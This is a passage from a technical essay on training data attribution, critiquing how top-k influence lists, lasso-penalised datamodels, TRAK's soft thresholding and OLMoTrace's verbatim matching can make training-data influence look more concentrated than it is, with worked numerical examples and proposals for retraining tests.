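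Skipped documents can score above s, so the total score of the unlisted documents can exceed the upper limit of (N − k) × s. Skipping also makes the top documents' share of the total score ambiguous. Suppose the scores of the listed documents add up to 3, those of ten skipped documents to 2, and those of all the others to 15. The top documents' share is 5 of 20, or 25%, if the skipped scores are genuine, and 3 of 18, or 17%, if they are errors. Readers can compute both shares if a paper reports the number of skipped documents and their combined score.

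Ruis and colleagues divide each document's score by the size of its gradient before they read the top documents, which removes some noise. The documents they describe therefore come from a different ranking than the one they use for their influence totals.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, discard the sign of the influence. They update a model on its own output, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely. A training sample's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two updated models. This score is never negative, so a reader can't tell which samples support the output and which oppose it.

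Berdoz and colleagues evaluate their lists with a version of the tail-patch test that trains on the top k samples together and measures how much the output's probability changes in either direction. For a model trained on literary texts, the average change was 98% for the top sample, 355% for the top 10 and 471% for the top 20, the longest list in this test. They suggest that influence on style is spread over many passages. Random samples also changed the probability by 43% to 54%, so documents far below any cutoff may matter for style too.

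### Verbatim matches in OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that searches the full training data of AllenAI's OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents, for exact matches with a model's response. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep a number of these spans equal to 5% of the response's tokens, favoring long spans with rare words.
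3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25 against the prompt and response.

An average response in Liu and colleagues' tests has 458 tokens, which gives 23 spans and up to 230 documents before merging. That number depends on the 5% rule and the cap of ten documents per span, which they chose to keep the display readable and the search fast. If a phrase occurs in 50,000 documents, the user sees only ten of them. An early version dropped any span with more than ten occurrences, which would have hidden the most heavily duplicated text. They removed that rule because many pretraining documents have more than ten copies.

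Matches have no influence scores to add up. Liu and colleagues write that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output". They also justify the approach with the heuristic that training examples with overlapping words are likely to be influential, which may be reasonable for choosing what to display but doesn't measure influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that matching text does not explain how a model combined several sources, for example in a translation or a poem.

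Small changes in wording can also push the true source down the list. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On 7-token snippets, OLMoTrace did better than a method based on sets of code fingerprints. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind in mean reciprocal rank, because the new names broke each snippet into short pieces that many files share.

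*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training passages by how similar their internal representations are to an output's, which can find related passages that are worded differently from the output. It calls this similarity a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

### Reports on the top and bottom few percent

Some studies describe both ends of the ranking but not the middle. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores examples without a query, by how much each one's training update moves the model's parameters toward their final values. For each interval between saved versions of a model, it samples 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas and reports which subjects make up the top 5% and the bottom 5%. Science and technology texts were common in the bottom group in the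 first half of training, and their share of the top group grew later.

The subject breakdown covers only the 130 highest-scoring and 130 lowest-scoring examples, leaving out the other 2,340. A subject can dominate both groups without contributing anything overall. Suppose half the texts on one subject score 10 and half score −10, while all the texts on another score 3. The first subject's scores would sum to zero, and the second would contribute the most without appearing in either group.

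The bottom group isn't necessarily harmful either. In a separate random sample of 1,000 examples per interval, Nishida and colleagues found that about 1% or fewer had negative scores for most of the first 70,000 training steps. Most of the bottom 5% in that period were therefore probably still helpful, but less so than the rest. The share of negative scores rose to 8–10% near the end of training.

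Ruis and colleagues count the sources of the top and bottom k documents for five values of k, from 50 to 500,000, a tenth of the documents they scanned. Among the top documents for reasoning questions, code sources other than StackExchange were about twice as common as expected from k = 50 to k = 50,000, so the result is unlikely to depend on one choice of cutoff. They found similar patterns at the bottom of the ranking, so the net effect of code on these answers could still be small.

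### Counting documents that recur across lists

Researchers who store only the top k documents for each query can count how many lists each document appears on. They may then conclude that a model relies on a small core of documents, but the length of the lists limits how many documents can appear at all. With 100 queries and ten documents per query, at most 1,000 different documents can appear. In a scan of 5 million documents, at least 99.98% are therefore on no list, however evenly influence is spread.

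Counting how many top-k lists a document appears on can also reverse the order of importance. Suppose document A scores 0.009 on each of 10,000 queries but always falls just below the cutoff. Document B scores 0.02 on ten of those queries and zero on the rest, and 0.02 is high enough to make the list. B appears on ten lists and A on none, even though A's total influence is 90 and B's is 0.2.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. When they divided each score by the size of the parameter change that the training image causes, 26,381 different images filled those places.

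The network and the training data were the same both times, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. Under plain influence, mislabeled and unusual images recur across the lists because they move the parameters a lot, which raises their scores on many test images. Those images may well have a broad effect on the model, but the count doesn't show that the roughly 45,000 training images that appear on no list had little influence.

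Recurrence may also come from the geometry of nearest-neighbor search. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbors of many others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measures this by counting, for each point, how many other points have it among their k nearest. *GICDM* (2026) also measures the proportion of points that are not among any other point's k nearest. It finds that both hubs and such points become more common as the number of dimensions grows, even for Gaussian data with no special structure.

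*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that hubs appear in top-k lists but not when each point's neighbors are all the points within a fixed distance, and calls the reason unclear. The paper does not test influence rankings. TrackStar also runs a top-k nearest-neighbor search, in 65,536 dimensions, so some of the passages that recur in its results could be hubs. Researchers could check by storing every document above a fixed score instead of a fixed number per query. A query with diffuse influence could then have a short or empty list.

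Complete scores allow a better comparison. Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. Many pairs that needed the same type of calculation had positively correlated scores, while most pairs of factual questions did not. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.0025 would reach their reported significance level, so the size of each correlation matters more than its p-value. The correlations were strongest for the larger model on questions about the slope of a line.

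Ruis and colleagues also found that documents explaining how to calculate a slope appeared 51 times in the larger model's top-100 lists for 20 slope questions, and that only eight documents accounted for all 51 appearances. They write that the model "relies on" these eight, but a document ranked 101st for every question would not have been counted. The correlations are better evidence that the same documents influence many slope questions, because they include every scanned document.

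### Lists as a way to find documents to read

A top-k list is often meant only to find examples worth reading, and the missing total doesn't matter for that purpose. A developer who finds a mislabeled image in a list can correct it without knowing its share of the influence. Someone who uses OLMoTrace to check a claim about the Space Needle can open the matching web page and judge whether it is reliable.

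Barshan and colleagues show that the best list depends on the reader's purpose. Their classifier correctly labeled the surname Vasyukov as Russian. The training names ranked highest by plain influence were all Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, which would help someone debugging it. The rescaled score returned names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov, which are a more natural explanation for a user.

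A list of top-ranked documents can still be a poor way to find relevant ones. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, up to 86% of the top-ranked documents had the right property for "there is" sentences, but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "herself", which BM25 recovered perfectly. Rankings can also change between training runs, so *Small edits, large models* treats a document's exact rank as supported only when that rank recurs in a substantial fraction of the paper's five runs.

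Researchers need more than a list of top-ranked documents to show that something is absent from the influential documents. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each query and, for the smaller model, found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. To check whether the scanned documents lacked the answers to the reasoning questions, they also searched a random subset of those documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual reasoning steps in documents outside the top 500.

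## Retraining experiments that fit or threshold document weights

Researchers who retrain a model on thousands of random subsets of the training data estimate the influence of every example, not only the top k. Some still set small estimates to zero with an L1 penalty or a threshold. Others keep every estimate, so readers can check how much of the apparent concentration comes from the zeros.

### The datamodels experiment

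Ilyas and colleagues ran their experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite photographs in 62 land-use classes, with 21,404 for training. They trained networks at several subsampling fractions:

| Subsampling fraction α | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW networks | FMoW accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | |
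| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

A datamodel describes networks trained on a fraction α of the data. At α = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network takes 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so 300,000 take 59 days of processor time. Networks trained on all the data reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on FMoW. Networks trained at small α are much worse than the network anyone would use.

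On both datasets, Ilyas and colleagues tuned λ separately for each target image. The comparison mentioned earlier, in which an unpenalized fit on 300,000 networks did worse than a tuned fit on 10,000, used CIFAR-10 networks.

### Does the failure at λ = 0 mean that the weights are sparse?

Two networks trained on the same subset give different margins, so each of the 50,000 fitted weights contains random error. Predicting the margin for one subset adds up 25,000 weights and their errors. Any penalty that shrinks the weights also shrinks the errors, and ridge does this without setting any weight to zero. The result therefore shows that a penalty controls estimation noise, but we can't tell whether the true weights are sparse without knowing how well dense weights would have done.

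Another comparison by Ilyas and colleagues makes a rough answer possible. They tested the lasso against the difference of means, which estimates each image's average effect without a penalty, by comparing networks trained with the image to networks trained without it. They measured how well each method predicted the outputs of new CIFAR-10 networks:

| Estimator | Output | Networks | Rank correlation | Mean squared error |
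| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | Correct or not | 25,000 | 0.028 | |
| Difference of means | Correct or not | 100,000 | 0.053 | |
| Difference of means | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 | 2.052 |
| Lasso | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 | 1.382 |

The choice of output affects the correlation more than the penalty does here. Switching from correctness to the margin quadruples it, while switching to the lasso raises it by half.

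Let V be the variance of a network's margin on a typical image, and let S be the part of V that a linear datamodel could predict.

1. With 50,000 images and 100,000 networks, the errors in the differences of means add about V × 50,000/100,000, or V/2, to the variance of the predictions.
2. The mean squared error is therefore (V − S) + V/2, which has to equal 2.052.
3. The squared correlation between predictions and margins is S² / (V(S + V/2)), which has to equal 0.213².

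Solving these gives V ≈ 1.55 and S ≈ 0.27. These estimates treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation and the average image as typical. As a check, the lasso's error of 1.382 means that it explains 11% of the variance, which implies a correlation of 0.33, close to the reported 0.320.

Even a perfect linear datamodel would explain only about 17% of the variance in a single network's margin. Ilyas and colleagues report a much higher correlation, above 0.99, because they average 100 networks for each subset and pool all the test images, some of which are much easier than others.

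An ordinary regression on 300,000 networks adds about 1.28 × 50,000/250,000, or 0.26, to the smallest possible error of 1.28. The resulting error of about 1.53 is barely below the 1.55 of a datamodel with no weights, which predicts the same margin for every subset. A ridge fit to 10,000 networks would come within 1% of the ordinary regression's error even if all 50,000 images had effects of similar size, so a tuned fit on 10,000 networks beating the ordinary regression is almost no evidence of sparsity.

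With 100,000 networks, the lasso captured about 0.17 of the 0.27 that a linear datamodel could predict, or roughly 60%. If the true effects all came from one normal distribution, ridge would be the best possible estimator, and it would capture only about 27% of the predictable amount. The real effects must therefore vary a lot in size, and a minority of images must account for most of the predictable variance.

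Those images might still hold a minority of the influence, since variance depends on squared effects. Suppose that 100 images, each with an effect of 0.08, account for all the variance that the lasso captured. Their effects add up to about 8. Suppose also that the other 49,900 images account for a tenth of the variance the lasso missed, and that half have a small positive effect and half an equal negative one. Each of these effects is only about 0.0009, far too small to detect, but the positive ones add up to about 23. The 100 images then hold about a quarter of the positive influence, while a datamodel that found only them would assign them all of it.

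### The number of non-zero weights

Ilyas and colleagues plot the distribution of the number of non-zero weights across the CIFAR-10 test images for each α. They don't break it down by λ or by the number of networks, but the soft-thresholding formula gives a rough idea of how much both matter.

Suppose that no training image has any effect in the earlier example, where 300,000 networks have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 48,000 of the 50,000 weights would still be non-zero at the smallest λ that Ilyas and colleagues tried for CIFAR-10 test images. About 310 would be non-zero at λ = 0.005, and none at 0.01, the largest λ they tried. With half as many networks, the count at λ = 0.005 would rise to about 2,600.

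Tuning λ narrows this range, but the number of non-zero weights still depends on the size of the experiment. As the number of networks grows, the standard errors shrink and the best threshold falls, so weaker effects get non-zero weights. The count therefore reflects how many effects the experiment can detect more than how many exist.

Ilyas and colleagues call their weight vectors both "sparse" and "relatively dense", and both descriptions can be right. Each vector is sparse because the lasso has set many of its entries to zero. "Relatively dense" appears in a caption about using the vectors to represent images, and it probably refers to how many directions the whole collection spans. The 500 most important directions explain only half of the variation among the training images' datamodel vectors, whereas ten directions explain about 90% of the variation in the network's own final-layer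 representation.

A collection of sparse vectors can span many directions. If each of 50,000 target images depended on a different single training image, every vector would have one non-zero entry, and together the vectors would span 50,000 directions. The high dimension therefore shows that different images depend on different training examples, but not that any one image depends on many.

### Concentration that comes from the subsampling fraction

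Redundant examples, such as the forty documents that state the same fact, get little weight when the subsets are large, so the choice of α can make influence look concentrated even without a penalty. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar photographs for the network to classify it correctly. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out all of the similar photographs, and the regression divides the resulting change in the network's output among them.

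A small example shows how much this can change a share. Suppose the margin rises by 1 if the subset contains image A, and by another 1 if it contains at least one of five interchangeable images. Each image enters the subset independently with probability α. Adding A always raises the margin by 1, but adding one of the five raises it only if the other four are absent, which has probability (1 − α)⁴.

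| α | Weight of image A | Weight of each of the five | Share held by image A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.656 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.410 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.004 | 98% |

With the same training data and learning algorithm, image A's share of the influence can range from 23% to 98%. Deleting A from the full set would have as large an effect as deleting the other five images together.

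A larger α sometimes works better. Ilyas and colleagues consider an unusual image that the network gets right only because of a few training images. Small subsets usually leave those images out, so the datamodel may spread the variation over a large group, while a larger α can isolate those images. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the datamodel at α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates that the one at α = 0.5 missed, and in other cases the reverse happened.

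They tested this explanation in a simulation with no penalty, using a linear regression on 125 training points with 150 on-off features, each on in 10% to 50% of the points. Since there are more features than points, they used the solution with the smallest weights. They refitted the model on a million random subsets and estimated the datamodels by ordinary least squares. Then they deleted all the points with a given feature and compared the actual change in predictions with the change the datamodels predicted.

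Datamodels with a larger α better predicted the effect of deleting rare features, and those with a smaller α better predicted the effect of deleting common ones. With a million subsets, sampling error is negligible, so neither a penalty nor noise can explain the pattern. The simulation measures how well datamodels predict the effect of removing groups, not top-k shares, but it confirms that α determines the size of group they detect.

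In the trained networks, Ilyas and colleagues found fewer non-zero weights at larger α, if that is what they mean by sparsity "decreasing". They see this as consistent with their explanation. Part of the difference may come from the number of networks they trained, which was five times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.5. If the margins are equally noisy at both, the standard errors at 0.1 are about a quarter smaller, so more weak effects pass the threshold.

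Some interactions remain hidden at every α. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the subset contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each group gets a quarter of the credit. An additive output, with 0.25 from each group, would give the same four scores. But deleting groups 1 and 2 lowers the interacting output from 1 to 0 and the additive one only to 0.5. A reader can't distinguish the two outputs from the scores or any shares computed from them.

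### Counting pairs above a threshold

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the difference of means to test the theory that data contain many rare kinds of example, and that a network has to memorize individual examples of each kind to classify new ones correctly. If the theory is right, some test images should depend on a single training image.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 networks on subsets of the smaller CIFAR-100. The influence of a training image on a test image is the fraction of networks trained with it that classify the test image correctly, minus the fraction for networks trained without it. A training image's memorization score is its influence on itself. The method is feasible because it reuses the same networks for every pair, whereas leaving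 out one example at a time would require millions of training runs for a set of 50,000.

A lemma by Ilyas and colleagues connects this estimator to datamodels. If each subset contains half the data, then as the number of networks grows, the weights from ordinary least squares on correctness approach half of Feldman and Zhang's influences, apart from a factor of 1 + 2/n for n training examples. The half appears because the regression codes inclusion as +1 and exclusion as −1, so adding an example changes its indicator by 2. The difference of means is therefore a datamodel fitted without a penalty, up to this scaling.

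Subsets of a fixed size still distort the influences when the penalty is removed. The difference of means, like a very small ridge penalty, centers the influences on zero, so examples that help less than average look slightly harmful, and clipping then drops them from the total.

Feldman and Zhang also apply a threshold before counting. They keep a pair only if both images belong to the same class, the training image has a memorization score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image is at least 0.15. On ImageNet this leaves 1,641 pairs, which include 1,462 different test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depend strongly on just one training image.

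A threshold is necessary because the influence estimates are noisy and there are so many pairs. With 2,000 networks, the standard error of an estimate can be as high as 0.024. At least 20 million same-class pairs on ImageNet have a training image that passes the memorization test, so a cutoff of 0.05 could let through hundreds of thousands of pairs by chance. At a cutoff of 0.15, roughly six standard errors, almost no pairs should pass by chance.

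The threshold also affects the finding that most of these test images depend on one training image, since a test image with one influence of 0.16 and ten of 0.14 counts as depending on one. The threshold tends to exclude training images that have substitutes. If a test image needs any one of three interchangeable training images, each matters only when the other two are missing, which has a probability of about 0.3², or 0.09, in subsets of 70%. None of the three reaches the 0.15 threshold, so the test image isn't counted.

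This is acceptable for Feldman and Zhang's purpose, since their theory predicts that many such pairs exist and they found many. But 1,298 out of 1,462 is not an estimate of how often predictions depend on a single example, because the 97% of the test set outside those 1,462 may depend on a few interchangeable images, on thousands of weak ones, or on images just below the cutoff.

### Soft thresholding in TRAK

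Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, wanted scores that predict retraining about as well as datamodels do but need far fewer networks. Their method, called TRAK, uses gradients from a small number of trained networks, and it has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that each example is represented by its gradient.
2. Project the gradients at random onto a few thousand dimensions.
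3. Score each training example with a standard formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression.
4. Average the scores' components over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Soft-threshold the averages.

They justify the fifth step by citing Ilyas and colleagues' finding that attribution scores are often sparse. But Ilyas and colleagues obtained those scores with a lasso, which they chose because they expected sparsity. So the evidence for sparsity and the decision to impose it rest partly on the same assumption.

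In the general description of the method, Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest linear datamodeling score. To compute this score, they add up the attribution scores of the examples in each random subset, then measure the rank correlation between these totals and the outputs of networks trained on the subsets. In their evaluation, they train five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training set and average the result over 2,000 test inputs.

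They keep the same number of non-zero scores for every test input. On CIFAR-10 they choose this number by cross-validation, provided they have at least 20 networks. On ImageNet they keep 1,000 scores per test image, because each class has about 1,300 training images. Those 1,000 scores cover less than 0.1% of the training set, and by construction they hold all of the influence.

Soft thresholding improved the datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, or on QNLI, where the language model BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. Park and colleagues suggest that an output may depend on fewer examples when there are more classes. CIFAR-2 and QNLI both have two classes, which fits this explanation, but four tasks are too few to separate the effect of the number of classes from the effects of other differences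 between the tasks.

QNLI is the only text task of the four, and on it the full set of scores predicted retraining at least as well as the thresholded set. A language model generating text chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If the benefit of thresholding depends on the number of classes, it might be larger for generated text than for QNLI, but results from a two-class task can't test that.

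### Why the datamodeling score cannot settle the share

A high datamodeling score does not confirm that influence is concentrated. The test subsets are all the same size, so, as with datamodel weights, adding a constant to every attribution score does not change the ranking of the subsets or the datamodeling score.

Suppose ten of 50,000 training images have a score of 0.5 and the rest have zero. Those ten hold 100% of the positive influence. Adding 0.001 to every score cuts their share to 9%. The two sets of scores have exactly the same datamodeling score, so tuning a threshold on the datamodeling score can't distinguish them.

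The datamodeling score is also sensitive to noise in retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as a correlation with the expected output of a retrained model and derives corrections for the training noise that remains when researchers average only a few networks. For CIFAR-10 with five networks per subset, the estimated variance is about 0.26 for the remaining noise and 0.27 for the predictable part, so even a perfect set of linear scores would have a correlation of only about 0.7. Noise should lower the correlation by the same factor at every threshold, so correcting for it would change the method's measured score but probably not which threshold scores best.

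Park and colleagues also compared TRAK's scores with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10. The average rank correlation was 0.26 with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20, compared with at most 0.03 for the other gradient methods they tried. They computed it only over training images with a non-zero datamodel weight, so it shows some agreement about the order of the images the lasso kept. It doesn't show whether TRAK also finds influence among the images the lasso removed.

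The random projection in TRAK's second step also affects the size of the scores. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that reducing d dimensions to k can shrink the scores of truly influential examples by a factor of order k/d, while the bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only by the square root of that factor. If k/d is 1/100, influential scores could fall a hundredfold and the bound on unrelated scores only tenfold. The gap between the two groups narrows, which makes influence look more diffuse before thresholding. If the gap closes, the threshold keeps examples that matter no more than those it removes, and the resulting zeros make influence look concentrated on the wrong examples.

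### A lasso on the parts of a prompt

Researchers use the same regression on language models to find which parts of a prompt influenced a response. They delete random parts of the prompt instead of random training examples, so they don't need to retrain the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a version that follows an earlier method called ContextCite. This version measures how each deletion changes the log-odds of the response (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the response's probability), then fits a lasso with λ fixed at 0.01.

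The paper gives two reasons for using a lasso: a language model often relies on only a few sources for a particular passage, and the lasso can work with fewer deletions than there are sources. Having fewer deletions than sources also creates the limit described earlier, because a fit to 100 deletions needs at most 100 non-zero weights, however many sources matter.

The fixed λ also sets a minimum effect size. The software halves the squared error in its objective, so the threshold is 0.04 if each source stays in the prompt half the time. A source that changes the log-odds by 0.03 would get a weight of zero, and so would each of 500 such sources, even though their combined effect is 15.

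An unpenalized fit is much easier to justify for sources in a prompt than for training data. The lasso on CIFAR-10 had to control the randomness of training, but a fixed language model gives the same response essentially the same probability each time it reads the same prompt. The remaining error comes from interactions between sources, and more deletions reduce its effect on the weights. For a prompt with 200 sources, 2,000 deletions would be enough to fit every weight by ordinary least squares and compare the top-k share with the lasso's.

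## Tests that remove the top-ranked documents

A lexical filter or an L1 penalty can determine which documents a researcher calls influential, but not how the model changes when someone deletes those documents and retrains it. If the filter missed the most influential documents, deleting the ones it selected will change the output less than expected. If the penalty gave zero weight to thousands of documents with real effects, deleting those documents will still change the output.

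In the earlier case with ten strong examples and 1,000 weak ones, the L1 fit with λ = 0.01 gave all the weight to the ten strong examples. Retraining without different groups would show that they hold only a third of the influence:

| Examples removed | Actual drop in the output | Drop predicted by the L1 fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ten strong examples | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Ten random examples | 0.15 on average | 0.05 on average |
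| Ten weak examples, ranked just below the strong ones | 0.1 | 0 |
| All 1,000 weak examples | 10.0 | 0 |

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares a model trained on everything with models retrained without each of these groups:

- **The top k documents.** This measures the influence of the documents that the ranking proposed.
- **A random k.** This shows how much the output changes when the training set merely gets a little smaller.
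- **The next-ranked k.** If removing these matters almost as much as removing the top k, influence continues well past the cutoff.
- **A large low-ranked group.** This measures the combined effect of many weak documents, which a top-k list or a penalty can hide.

Each version needs several training seeds, because retraining on identical data also changes the output. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. With five seeds per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.63, which is small enough to detect the drops of 5 and 10 in the table. Measuring the drop of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 800 seeds per version. Large groups are much easier to test than small ones when individual effects are weak.

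The number of training steps should stay fixed, since otherwise a model trained on less data also gets fewer updates. The test must also use newly retrained models. If researchers rank documents using one set of retrained models and then measure the influence of the top k on the same set, documents that ranked high by chance will look influential again.

A low-ranked group may contain documents that push the output in opposite directions. Removing the whole group measures only their net effect, so individual documents may still matter even if the result is near zero.

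### How many images it takes to flip a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues used retraining to estimate the data support of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images. Their search starts from the datamodel weights:

1. Delete the 10 training images with the largest weights for the test image, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on.
2. Retrain a few networks without each group and average their margins on the test image.
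3. Interpolate between these averages to estimate how many deletions would bring the margin to zero.
4. Add 20% to that number to be safe.
5. Delete that many top-weighted images, retrain several networks and check that they misclassify the test image on average.

About half of the 300 test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer (0.5% of the training set). More than a quarter had a support below 100, and a fifth below 40. Retraining confirmed the estimate for over 90% of the 300 test images.

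The introduction to the same paper gives the median as under 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the 20% safety margin, which would raise 200 to 240.

The same search was run with three other rankings: influence functions, gradient products summed over training, and distance between the images' internal representations. The best of these needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the test images, and retraining confirmed only 60% of the estimates from these rankings. The choice of images to delete therefore matters a lot, and datamodel weights choose better ones than the other rankings do.

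The lasso that produced the weights can only bias the estimates of data support upward. If it gave an important image zero weight, the search would miss that image and need more deletions. Once retraining confirms that deleting a set of images flips the prediction, the true data support can't be larger than that set, however the set was chosen.

Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect than deleting them. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. Mislabeled images train the network toward a wrong answer, while deletion only removes evidence for the right one, so the 35-image result is a poor measure of how much influence the original images had.

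### Why a small data support can go with diffuse influence

In the first section's example, deleting 51 equally influential documents flipped an answer because the margin was small. More generally, suppose the effects are additive, the margin is M and the total positive influence is P. Bringing the margin to zero means deleting images whose effects add up to M. Their share of the positive influence is therefore

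share held by the data support = M / P

whether it takes 40 images or 4,000. If 25,000 training images all had the same positive effect and M were 1% of P, the data support would be 250 images. That matches the median in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but no image would matter more than any other.

The variance estimate from the previous section limits how much of the result equal effects can explain. A linear datamodel could predict about 0.27 of the variance in a typical image's margin at α = 0.5. If half of the 50,000 training images each raised the margin and the other half each lowered it by the same amount, that amount would be about 0.005. Deleting 250 helpful images would then lower the margin by about 1.2, and deleting 40 by about 0.2.

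Deleting 250 images would flip the prediction on a test image with a margin of 5 only if the deleted images had an average effect of 0.02, about four times the equal-effects figure. A small data support is therefore evidence of unequal influence if the margin is large. The calculation is rough because it applies effects measured on half of the data to deletions from the full set. It also leaves P, and therefore the share, unknown.

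### Predicting the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 images

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the datamodel weights predict how much the margin changes, not just whether the prediction flips. For each test image, they deleted groups of training images in six sizes, from 10 to 1,280 (0.02% to 2.6% of the training set). At each size, they chose one group by each of the three other rankings, one by the largest datamodel weights and one by the most negative weights.

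Across all images and groups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite photographs in FMoW. Even a crude predictor would get much of the order right, because removing 1,280 helpful images usually matters much more than removing ten, and removing harmful images has the opposite effect. The correlations were even higher within each of the five ways of choosing the groups, so differences between those ways don't explain the high correlations, but differences in group size still could.

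The three rankings that don't use datamodel weights can pick images that the lasso gave zero weight, so this test is partly independent of the penalty. But all five methods select images with an unusual connection to the test image, and none deletes a large group of apparently unimportant images.

Such a group could have been informative. In the previous section's example, about 25,000 weak images each raise the margin by 0.0009, but the lasso gives them all a weight of zero. Deleting 1,280 of them would lower the margin by more than 1, while the datamodel would predict no change.

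### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues used to choose TRAK's threshold, tests random subsets instead of top-ranked groups. It is the rank correlation, across subsets, between a subset's summed attribution scores and the average output of models retrained on that subset. In *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a gradient method that needs less storage, computing the score for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) took 500 training runs. The researchers trained the model five times on each of 100 random halves of 232,585 text sequences.

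Like the accuracy of an L1 fit, the score is insensitive to many small effects because their total barely changes from one random subset to the next. If effects are additive and an attribution method scores some examples correctly and sets the rest to zero, its correlation with the retrained models' average output is √v, where v is the fraction of the variance due to the examples it kept. In the case with 1,010 examples, a method that kept only the ten strong ones would have a correlation of 0.98, despite missing two thirds of the influence.

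Errors in practice are large enough to hide a 2% loss, such as a drop from a perfect score of 1 to 0.98. The highest datamodeling score in an ablation in *LoRIF* is 0.39, with an error of about 0.012, and 2% of that score is only 0.008.

Training randomness also lowers the score, as the previous section showed for CIFAR-10, but the size of the effect depends on the task. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* estimates that the seed contributes 3.43 times as much variance as the subset for CIFAR-10, 0.39 times as much for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 times as much for BERT on QNLI.

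The paper corrects for this noise by training at least two models on each subset. It estimates the noise variance from the differences between models trained on the same subset, then subtracts it from the total variance before computing the correlation. Two models per subset reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The same correction would save compute in a top-k removal test, because it shows how many seeds each version needs.

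Adding up individual scores can also miss interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* compares direct predictions for subsets with predictions that add up individual scores. On a task with eight groups of data, adding up the scores lowered the correlation for every nonlinear model tested. The paper concludes that the datamodeling score is not enough on its own to evaluate such models, and it also measures errors on actual removals.

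### MAGIC and exact influence scores

Influence functions for large models approximate the effect of changing a document's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute that effect exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run:

1. Fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the trained model depends only on the weight given to each example in the loss.
2. Train with every weight equal to 1, saving some intermediate states.
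3. Work backward from the last training step to the first. At each step, compute how the query's final loss depends on the model's state and how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the state.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight, without a candidate pool or an L1 penalty. To predict the effect of deleting a group of examples, they add up the examples' derivatives and change the sign.

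MAGIC's predictions were checked by deleting random groups of training examples and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. For a CIFAR-10 network and random deletions of 1% of the training set, MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instruction data, the score was 0.97 for predicting losses on multiple-choice exam questions, while existing methods did no better than chance.

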